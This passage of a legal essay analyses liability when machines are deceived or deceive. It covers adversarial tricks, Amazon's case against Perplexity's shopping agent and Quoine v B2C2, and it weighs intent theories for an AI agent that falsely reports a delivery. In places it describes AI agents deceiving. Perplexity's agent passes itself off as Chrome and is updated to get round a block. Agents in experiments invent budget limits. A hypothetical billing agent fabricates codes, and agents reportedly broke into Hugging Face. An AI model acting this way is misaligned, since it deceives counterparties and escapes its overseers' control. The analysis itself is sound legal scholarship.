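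A case in which the founder damages nothing is a better test of the narrow reading. Suppose he paints a mural on his own wall, opposite the rival's plant, with a pattern that makes the rival's cars brake hard. He has not touched a road sign, and human drivers see only a mural. If a car behind runs into one that has braked, he may be liable for the injury. If the cars merely stop all day and the rival loses customers, it is much less obvious which offence he has committed. A legislature could make it a specific offence to deliberately mislead a vehicle's sensors, just as the US Congress wrote a specific law for ticket bots. That would be safer than stretching the CFAA, because it would not apply to T-shirts.

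### Researchers who lie to machines

Where the law draws the line matters especially to security researchers, because they find these weaknesses by deceiving machines on purpose. American copyright law has an exemption for encryption research, but the CFAA has no research exemption. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that strict terms of use deter university researchers but not serious attackers, who ignore them. EFF still considers the CFAA outdated and vague despite the recent court rulings and the change in federal policy (*Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, 2025).

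Fraud law may now be a larger worry than the CFAA. Xiao and colleagues came to this view while planning a study of websites' age checks, in which participants would put on simple disguises and present various identity cards. They designed the study to avoid any unauthorised access and, working with a legal clinic, found that the CFAA was not the obstacle. Fraud law was the concern because they would be showing false data to a system to see how it responded, and the 2022 policy does not cover fraud.

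A researcher who obtains no money might still be liable for wire fraud. The Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property under the wire fraud statute, so learning how a company's checks work could be enough. The prosecution of Aaron Swartz, who downloaded large numbers of articles from the academic database JSTOR, is a partial precedent. Prosecutors alleged wire fraud partly because he had changed the network addresses that identified his computer. Xiao and colleagues also fear that prosecutions could be politically motivated. A state that requires age checks might prosecute people who show that the checks don't work.

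Other decisions favour researchers. A federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover television reporters because a scheme to expose bad practices is not a scheme to defraud. Another federal court recognised that academics have a free speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" to websites. An intent to "deceive and cheat" is also hard to attribute to someone who plans to publish the result. A conviction for honest research therefore seems unlikely, but a university's lawyers may stop a study over a much smaller risk.

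Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to get permission where possible, pay the normal price for any paid service, and avoid obtaining anything of value. Ideally, the researcher tests a copy of the system that reports only whether it would have let her in.

### The maker's duty to expect tricks

The law could hold companies responsible when their systems are tricked, as well as the founders and shoplifters who trick them. The FTC already brings complaints against companies whose poor security exposes customers' personal information, treating this as an unfair or deceptive practice. Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate tricking can be just as unfair. If a company would face a complaint for selling a car that strangers can easily break into, it should also face one for selling a car that they can easily mislead.

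They admit that this is in tension with their warning against calling tricks hacking. They answer that the FTC could treat poor resistance to known adversarial techniques as a separate kind of unfairness, without defining hacking. This is persuasive, because whether a company took reasonable care and whether a stranger committed a crime are different questions, and the law can be strict about the first and cautious about the second. The narrow reading of the CFAA also makes the maker's duty more useful, because a company that cannot rely on prosecutors has more reason to improve its detector.

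It is hard to decide how much resistance to such attacks is reasonable. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* considers a camera drone that causes damage because an adversarial example fooled its image recognition. It cites research suggesting that any model that makes some errors on ordinary tests will also have adversarial examples. If so, even a maker who used the best available system would have sold one that somebody could fool. In 2018 courts had no industry standard for judging whether that was negligent, and they had generally not held software makers liable under product liability law for conventional attacks either.

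Regulators would do better to start with simple tricks, such as wigs, which a company that sells identity checks can be expected to test for. No maker can promise that its detector will withstand every sticker a laboratory might design.

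## Amazon's case against Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Amazon alleges that Perplexity's shopping agent identifies itself as an ordinary web browser when it visits Amazon's online store, so that Amazon cannot tell when software is doing the clicking. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Amazon would probably lose. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents under the CFAA. The judges did not need to decide whether the alleged disguise was lawful.

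### How the Assistant shops

Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that people install on their own computers, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer logged in to her Amazon account asks the Assistant to reorder printer toner. Comet takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model works out the next step. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click a button, and Comet carries it out on the customer's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes this exchange, which repeats until the job is done.

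Perplexity's agent sends Amazon requests from the customer's computer, under her login. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's Really at the Keyboard* that these requests resemble ordinary browser activity. Perplexity says her login details stay on her own device (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Perplexity can describe a purchase as the customer shopping with an unusually capable browser, while Amazon can describe the same purchase as Perplexity operating the customer's account, because Perplexity's servers receive each page and determine each click.

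### The name in the request

A browser normally sends a user-agent string with every request to a website. This short line of text names the browser and the operating system, and websites use it to adapt their pages and to recognise automated visitors. A search engine's crawler usually sends its own name, so a site can admit or refuse it. But nothing guarantees that the string is accurate. The browser's maker decides what it contains, and makers have never been strict about accuracy. Chrome's string also includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", because some older websites sent their better pages only to browsers with those names.

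Amazon wanted Perplexity to use a string that identified the Assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon wrote that its Conditions of Use require AI agents to act transparently, and that Perplexity had tried to conceal the Assistant by "misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome". Amazon had explained the requirement to Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, in early August, and Perplexity had refused to comply. Refusing made commercial sense because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the string would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

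In its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Amazon also alleges that Shevelenko falsely told the company that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity marketed it as agentic. If that is true, Perplexity misled a person at Amazon as well as Amazon's computers, much as Michael Smith lied to his distributors about his fake listeners.

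Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sued the company in November. It called the Assistant's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity had already accused Amazon of "bullying" and called its demands a threat to user choice.

### An injunction built on an older Facebook case

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store until trial. Amazon had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision.

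Power ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent invitations to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter, even though its users had given permission. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If he walks into the bank with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's to go back.

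The parallel with Perplexity is close. Amazon's customers had given the Assistant access, Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, and Perplexity had bypassed a barrier. Judge Chesney found that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization regardless of what the customers had permitted.

In his post *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy criticizes the judge for making no effort to ask whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant to whom the customer has delegated a task. The criticism is fair but a little hard on a trial judge, because *Power Ventures* was binding on her and seemed to make the customer's wishes irrelevant.

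The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold the week it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### A tool in the customer's hands

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said that a 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Both remarks come from a Reuters report on the investment site Stockopedia. Another report, summarised by Law360, described a judge's concern about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. In August, Tung and Hinderaker joined an opinion by Judge Milan Smith that vacated the injunction.

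The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The opinion, quoted at length in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), describes the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". For the meaning of "whoever", the judges cited a definition from the federal chapter on firearms. That definition covers companies as well as individuals, so finding that the Assistant was not a person did not by itself clear Perplexity. Someone can be liable for how they use a tool, so the judges also had to decide who was using this one.

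The judges held that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, because she gives the Assistant its task and her own computer contacts Amazon. They relied on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for how the system works, calling it the clearest account available. They distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same basis, since Power itself had entered Facebook's computers. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it did not matter under the CFAA that Amazon had told it to stay away.

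The judges found support in the rule of lenity, the principle that courts should resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in this civil suit because the CFAA is also a criminal statute. The judges feared that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent.

Amazon also sued under a California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. McCarthy notes that this law is broader than the CFAA because it covers a person who causes access as well as one who gains it, but the judges again treated only the customer as that person. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because two parties can cause the same access. The customer causes the Assistant's visit by asking for toner, and Perplexity's servers determine the individual clicks.

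Finally, the judges weighed the practical effects of an injunction. Judge Smith wrote that it would "impair consumer choice" and needlessly hold back a new technology (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

### Who is shopping?

Amazon's best argument against this reasoning is about who controls the shopping. A customer with an ordinary browser reads the page and decides what to click, whereas a customer with the Assistant can leave while a model on Perplexity's servers compares products and picks one. It seems odd for liability to depend on which computer sends the last message to Amazon, since Perplexity chose that arrangement when it designed Comet. Under that test, Power might have escaped liability by sending its instructions through a program on its users' computers.

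Perplexity can answer that the account, the money and the decision to buy are all the customer's. Other software also acts for people on websites, including password managers that fill in login forms and screen readers that blind people use to navigate pages. If the maker of such a program were considered to "access" every site its users visited, any website could expose the maker to prosecution just by sending a letter. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that liability for automated tools would also deter journalists and researchers.

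The legal scholar Orin Kerr favours a different test. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026), a post discussing the case shortly after the June hearing, he argues that someone who uses another person's password has that person's permission if, and only if, they are acting as that person's agent. He compares this with a man who gives an employee his house key to feed his pets. Under this test, the employee may come in to feed the animals but not to look through the filing cabinet.

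Kerr's test would allow the Assistant to search for the toner and pay for it, whichever computer sent the requests. Perplexity would lose that protection if it used the customer's open account to gather Amazon's prices for its own purposes. People often lend keys for errands, so Judge Tung's remark about the key is less damaging to Perplexity than it sounds.

This is a better test than the court's because it depends on what the agent does in the account rather than on how a company has arranged its servers. But it is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, where users had also given Power permission, and a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The judges avoided this problem by holding that Perplexity did not access anything.

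Law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's post, compares the ruling with two older cases. In *Cablevision*, a cable company let customers record television programmes on equipment it ran, and a court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. That holding supports Perplexity. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software. As Goldman understands the facts, which remain murky, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks.

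Goldman suggests that a supplier may become legally responsible once its help to users crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". This would reconcile the cases, but Goldman expects it to produce inconsistent judgments and high legal costs. A small developer could hardly know in advance which side of the line it was on. Perplexity's quick update after the August barrier looks like help of this kind, although the Ninth Circuit did not think the update meant that Perplexity itself had accessed the store.

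### Does an agent have to identify itself?

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled only on "access" under the computer statutes, and only on the evidence then before them about the Assistant and Amazon.com. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

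The user-agent string played little part in this reasoning. Under the CFAA, a visitor who has been told to stay out does not gain permission by identifying himself truthfully, and a visitor with permission does not lose it merely by disguising himself. A disguise can help show that a visitor knew he was unwelcome, but that matters only once a court has found that he accessed a computer.

The CFAA does not require anyone to identify themselves to a website, though Amazon's terms require agents to do so. The BOTS Act covers only tickets. That leaves fraud law, which Amazon did not rely on in the claims that reached the Ninth Circuit.

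To claim fraud, Amazon would first have to identify something false. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source code underlying Google Chrome, so Perplexity could say that a Chrome string describes its browser well enough. It could also say that nobody takes these strings literally, given what Chrome's own string contains. Amazon's stronger argument would be that the Assistant's requests imply that a person is choosing the clicks. Prosecutors made a similar argument about Smith's plays and had contracts to support it. Amazon's terms could support its argument in the same way if Perplexity had agreed to them, but the popup that Amazon now shows to users of another agent refers only to its customers' agreement.

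Materiality would be easier to prove than it was against the Ethereum traders. Amazon wanted to identify the Assistant in order to block it, and an accurate user-agent string would have changed how Amazon's computers responded.

A wire fraud claim would probably fail on intent, because nobody is cheating Amazon in any ordinary sense. The customer gets her toner and pays full price. After *Kousisis*, a prosecutor could still argue that the scheme obtained the toner itself. But wire fraud in the Ninth Circuit requires an intent to "deceive and cheat", which is hard to find in an order the seller would have accepted if the customer had clicked the buttons herself. Amazon's objection is to the way people shop. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports its complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without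 regard to their shopping history.

The holding that the customer acts also leaves open who is speaking to Amazon. Her computer sends the string, but Perplexity decided what it would contain, and she has probably never heard of it. A court could reasonably hold that the customer accesses the store while Perplexity makes the statement about who is visiting. That would be less of a problem than the wholesaler's 14:02 reading, which no human knew about. Amazon alleges that Perplexity "purposely configured" Comet to keep the Assistant unidentified. If that is true, people at the company knew what the software would send.

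Whether the law should require agents to identify themselves is a harder question. Goldman accepts that websites need the power to keep out hostile traffic, which is difficult if they can't tell one visitor from another, but expects them to claim more power than they need. A shop that can recognise a rival's agent can exclude it for reasons unrelated to security, and Amazon has a commercial interest in how customers find products. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which a large store may turn them away, a combination that courts can't easily achieve with a statute about hacking.

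### The customer's own risk

If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, she may also be breaking the law. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the CFAA, the California statute or some other theory. Such suits would be strange, since the judges invoked the rule of lenity partly to protect those users.

Her risk under the CFAA seems small. She has an account and a valid password, so the gate is up in the sense of *Van Buren*. Even in *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough on its own for liability. Her risk would be greater if Amazon closed her account, or told her personally to stay out, and she sent the Assistant back anyway.

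Contract law is a more realistic threat. If a customer has accepted terms that exclude unidentified agents, she breaks those terms by using one. Amazon would struggle to show any damage from a single order of toner, and suing shoppers would be bad for business, but it could close her account. Goldman worries more that other websites will write similar terms. People would then have to check what each site permits before letting an agent visit it, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

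### From hacking law to contract law

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider the August ruling, FindLaw (2026) reported. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that its decision should not "occupy the field" in an area with so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The standard matters because appeals courts normally give a trial judge some latitude over a preliminary injunction, and the panel had given Judge Chesney very little. The court denied Amazon's request on 10 September.

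The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that the complaint now relies on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted". This accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant reaches the store. The August ruling holds only for the evidence the judges had, and they believed that customers' computers, not Perplexity's, contacted Amazon. Evidence to the contrary would make the case much more like *Power Ventures*.

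Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a popup that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". The message went to Amazon's customers, whom the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could regulate through its terms. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

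Some of Amazon's objections to Meta's agent, Muse, are familiar from the Perplexity case. Amazon says the agent does not identify itself and that Meta never announced it would visit the store. It also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods", because the details go into secure storage that lets the agent use them without seeing them. That may reassure customers, but it could weaken Meta's position in court if the storage belongs to Meta, since Perplexity benefited from having so much of the process happen on the customer's own machine.

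An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits the Assistant less well than it fits a company that runs its own marketplace, because a restaurant that refuses a delivery app will usually still serve a customer who sends a friend to collect her dinner.

### A more independent agent

The judges wrote about the Assistant as it "currently" is. Suppose instead that the customer tells an agent in January to keep her office in supplies. In March, it logs in to Amazon from a server in Perplexity's data centre and orders toner. No part of this happens on her computer, and she doesn't know about the order until the parcel arrives.

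Running the agent on Perplexity's computers instead of the customer's would probably hurt Perplexity more than the agent's independence. Perplexity's own machines would be contacting Amazon after Amazon had told it to stop, as Power did with Facebook. Perplexity could cite *Cablevision*, where the recording equipment did not belong to the customer either, but Cablevision's customers chose a particular programme, while this customer only asked for supplies.

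The CFAA also requires access to be intentional, which is harder to establish when an agent acts independently. If the customer never mentioned Amazon and would have told the agent to avoid it had anyone asked, it is hard to say that she intended to enter the store. Perplexity may not have intended the visit either if it only supplied a general-purpose agent, and the agent, as a tool, can't intend anything. A court might treat the customer's broad instruction as covering whatever steps were likely to follow from it. That approach works fairly well for a toner purchase, but much less well for an agent that goes far beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

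Kerr's test works better for the sleeping customer, since an agent can run an errand without supervision. Under the test, the agent would also lack her permission when it did something outside the errand. But that would establish only that the access was unauthorised, and would not answer Judge Hinderaker's question about intent.

Under the August ruling's reasoning, the furniture wholesaler itself accessed the hotel chain's payment program, because its agent is only a tool. But the Ninth Circuit did not consider what a person must know to be responsible for a false message that their tool wrote.

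## Quoine v B2C2 and whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In Quoine v B2C2, a civil case about a bad bargain, the Singapore courts considered what a person must know to be responsible for what a program does. The country's highest court held in 2020, by four to one, that the relevant knowledge is mainly the programmer's. Nobody in the case had lied, but a court that has to decide what a company "knew" when its software acted will probably start with this judgment.

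### Thirteen trades at midnight

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. It used a program to place these orders based on prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The program's error alerts were switched off, so nobody noticed. Over the next six days, the offers to trade ether for bitcoin dwindled until hardly any were left.

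In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal describes what happened around midnight on 19 April. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because there were so few offers on the exchange, its software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, another trading firm, whose software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

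In thirteen trades at roughly 250 times the market price, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin. The buyers' accounts did not contain most of that bitcoin. The software had sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

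Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side merely should have known, provided it behaved unconscionably. Under either rule, Quoine had to prove something about B2C2's state of mind, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened at midnight.

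### The programmer's knowledge

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, relied on the fact that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The software could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the strange price could be traced to a person who had chosen it. The majority asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

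The majority found that he had not. He had included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. To know of the customers' mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

Under the rule, a programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not the exact mistake. The relevant knowledge also includes anything the person running the program learns between the writing of the program and the trade. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left his software on to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2. He emailed Quoine under the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown", but only on the morning after the trades.

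Quoine asked the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before midnight. The majority called this artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through software without a right to review the results, and the majority would not add one. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That was enough to defeat the claim that the contracts were void, whatever Boonen knew.

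### Lord Mance's honest trader

Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a major error. Boonen himself had concluded at 6.15 the next morning that they were the result of such an error. His firm was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could see that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market.

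Lord Mance's main criticism was that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet. No programmer can foresee a particular breakdown, so the losing side has to show that every conceivable trade at the fallback price would have been a mistake. A human buyer doesn't get that protection. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he obviously means per piece, a buyer who realises this cannot hold him to it. Lord Mance saw computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and thought that people who trade through them have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

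On these facts, the dissent is more persuasive. B2C2 had done nothing to earn about 3,080 extra bitcoin and could have returned them. The majority's best argument is certainty, because other people may have relied on a trade before someone declares it a mistake. To address this, Lord Mance would have made such contracts reversible instead of void from the start, so that anyone who had innocently bought the bitcoin from B2C2 could keep it. His test would still be hard to apply to less extreme prices. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly a mistake, but traders might disagree about one three times the market rate.

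His test credits B2C2 with knowledge that nobody there had at the time. That is fair when B2C2 only has to return a windfall, but it would be a poor reason to send someone to prison. He pointed out that English courts, including the criminal courts, already judge dishonesty by an objective standard. But they apply that standard only after establishing what the accused actually knew. The furniture wholesaler's manager did not know on Friday that the agent had reported a delivery at 14:02, so the objective standard cannot make him guilty of sending the reading. The standard becomes relevant on Monday, when he sees the £40,000 and knows that the furniture is still in the yard, because an honest manager would then return the money or deliver the furniture.

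### When nobody wrote the deceptive step

The majority's rule suits B2C2's software because Boonen had typed in the number 10 and could explain why. A court working backwards from the 14:02 reading would find the instruction to get the invoices paid and an AI model that a developer had trained on vast amounts of data, but nobody who had decided that the agent should report undelivered furniture as delivered. The developer may even have trained the model to be honest. If the court applied the rule strictly, it would conclude that nobody had the relevant knowledge, and the wholesaler would be better off than if a clerk had sent the reading.

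The judges emphasised that the software was deterministic, but the rule probably depends instead on a person having chosen what the software does. A developer can set up an AI model so that it always gives the same answer to the same question, even though nobody chose that answer.

The trial judge in *Quoine* contrasted a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it, with a robot, where it is that of the programmer. He added that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An AI agent partly resembles both the blender and the robot, because the person who gives it a task and its training each determine much of what it does.

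Courts can still apply part of the majority's reasoning to AI agents. They could ask whether the wholesaler knew that its agent produced this type of false reading and left it running anyway. That would shift attention from the programmer to the business that uses the software.

### Other places to look for a mental element

Courts and scholars have other ways to supply a mental element when no human planned a falsehood. The table shows how five of them apply to the 14:02 reading.

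| Rule | What a court would examine | Criminal guilt | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | What the manager asked for | Only if he asked for a lie or knowingly accepted one | On the same condition |
| Recklessness in deployment | What the wholesaler knew about the risk | Possible for some offences, difficult for wire fraud | Yes, if it knew of the risk |
| The company's collective knowledge | What all the employees knew between them | Unlikely where the offence requires intent | Possible |
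| The agent as an employee | Whether the agent was doing its assigned work | No, because the agent has no guilty mind to attribute | Yes, if the court accepts the analogy |
| Objective standards | Whether the wholesaler took reasonable care | Not under existing fraud offences | Yes |

#### The instruction

A 2025 law-firm article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes a hypothetical struggling hospital whose AI agent bills the US government, with instructions to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more money and begins using false billing codes. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and the article concludes that no human did so and that the hospital's staff were at worst negligent.

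The order to get every invoice paid by the weekend is just as innocent. An instruction can support a conviction if it amounts to a request to lie, such as when a manager writes that the readings must show a delivery by Friday whatever the drivers report. The agent is then the manager's tool, as the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant. The strongest objection to relying on the instruction is that this rewards managers for being vague. A manager can set a target that nobody could meet honestly, add a line about obeying the law, and later use the instruction as evidence that he meant well.

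#### Recklessness

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would look at the decision to deploy the agent. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He need not intend the harm or foresee exactly how it will happen.

Gervais and Nay support this argument with two experiments. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, one AI agent tried to keep the cost down and another tried to maximise revenue. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to deceive each other. In another 50 trials, an agent had to build a server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They argue that as such evidence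 accumulates, businesses will find it harder to call an agent's lie a freak accident. A business that deliberately avoids testing its agent may be wilfully blind, which the law can treat as knowledge.

The main difficulty is proving that the wholesaler knew of a substantial risk that this agent would send a false delivery reading, not just that agents sometimes lie. Almost everyone who uses agents knows that they sometimes lie. If that were enough, nearly every deployment would be reckless, a conclusion that Gervais and Nay reject. Their negotiation experiment is also weak evidence about delivery records, because human buyers often bluff about their budgets without anyone calling it fraud, while a false delivery record is much more serious. A prosecutor would do better with evidence that the wholesaler knew of earlier false readings by its own agent.

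Recklessness must also be enough for the offence. Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive and cheat. American courts have sometimes accepted reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of that intent, but typically when the accused knew he was making a statement. The wholesaler's manager did not know there was a statement. Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offences, which would punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm followed. They have high-risk uses in mind, and such an offence would be hard to justify for furniture invoices.

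#### The company's knowledge

American courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. Gervais and Nay cite a 1987 case against the Bank of New England for this doctrine. At the wholesaler, a yard worker knows the lorry has not left, and a clerk in accounts knows the hotel chain has paid for the order. Together, they know the company has been paid for furniture it has not delivered.

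Combining employees' states of mind works better for establishing a company's knowledge than its intent, because two employees who each act honestly have not together planned to cheat. The Mondaq article quotes a 2009 appeals court decision involving Philip Morris, under which a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". The clerk also learned of the payment only after the money had arrived.

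A prosecutor might argue that the company also knows whatever is in its computers. The agent's data contained the lorry's true location and its message gave a false one, so on this view the wholesaler knew both at 14:02. But then a business would "know" about every contradiction in its databases, and many clerical errors would look like lies.

#### The agent as an employee

If a salesman lies to a customer in the course of his work, his employer may have to compensate the customer even if it never wanted him to lie. Gervais and Nay would treat AI agents similarly. In their view, a business that gives an agent a broad mandate takes the risk of how the agent uses its discretion, so greater autonomy is a reason to hold the business responsible. This is an easy case for them because the wholesaler's agent sent the reading as part of its assigned work.

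The objection, which Rillotta and Robbins's version of the analogy also faced, is that the salesman intended to deceive, while the agent has no intention for the law to attribute to the business.

Gervais and Nay answer that legal intent has never depended only on what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), an American court held a man to his agreement to sell his farm, though he claimed he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also find intent in companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court may treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It should consider how independently the agent acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages reliance, how opaque it is, and where the business uses it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also propose a legal fiction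 to help courts trace blame through an AI system to the people behind it.

This answer is convincing for contracts, where the law protects people who take words at face value, but much weaker for fraud. A court can infer a fraudster's intent from his persistence, but an agent's persistence is not evidence of what any person was thinking unless that person knew about it. The comparison with companies is also imperfect. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it.

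Some of the proposed factors also fit machine deception badly. Encouraging reliance makes sense when a lonely person trusts a chatbot, but the hotel chain's payment program does not trust anyone. Opacity may justify making a business pay for harm it cannot explain, but it does not suggest that anyone intended the harm.

Gervais and Nay would not attribute a guilty mind to the agent in criminal law, because a court cannot meaningfully blame or punish an AI system. They want criminal law to remain a backstop. Their employee analogy is therefore mainly useful for compensation.

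#### Standards that ignore intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would largely stop looking for a state of mind. They describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for other people. They argue that the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where an offence or a civil wrong requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program should be held to a standard of reasonableness instead. Otherwise a business could reduce its duties by replacing an employee with software.

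The presumption is simple to apply in the wholesaler's case. A false delivery reading foreseeably leads to a payment, so the law would treat the agent as having intended that payment. The duty of care would raise more practical questions, such as why the agent could write its own readings and whether anyone compared them with the lorry's actual position.

Ayres and Balkin defend this by arguing that the law uses subjective standards, which depend on what a defendant was thinking, to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for every false statement about a politician, for example, they would be afraid to say true things as well. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective standard.

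This argument overlooks who would be punished. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that the people and companies behind a program are always the responsible parties. Those people do have liberty, and the threat of prison could deter them from using agents in harmless and valuable ways. The argument is therefore persuasive for damages but not for criminal guilt. The Mondaq article adds a constitutional difficulty, since American courts generally require "some form of personal blameworthiness" before a person can be imprisoned for someone else's act. Some statutes now bar defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but losing that defense does not establish that a defendant had intent.

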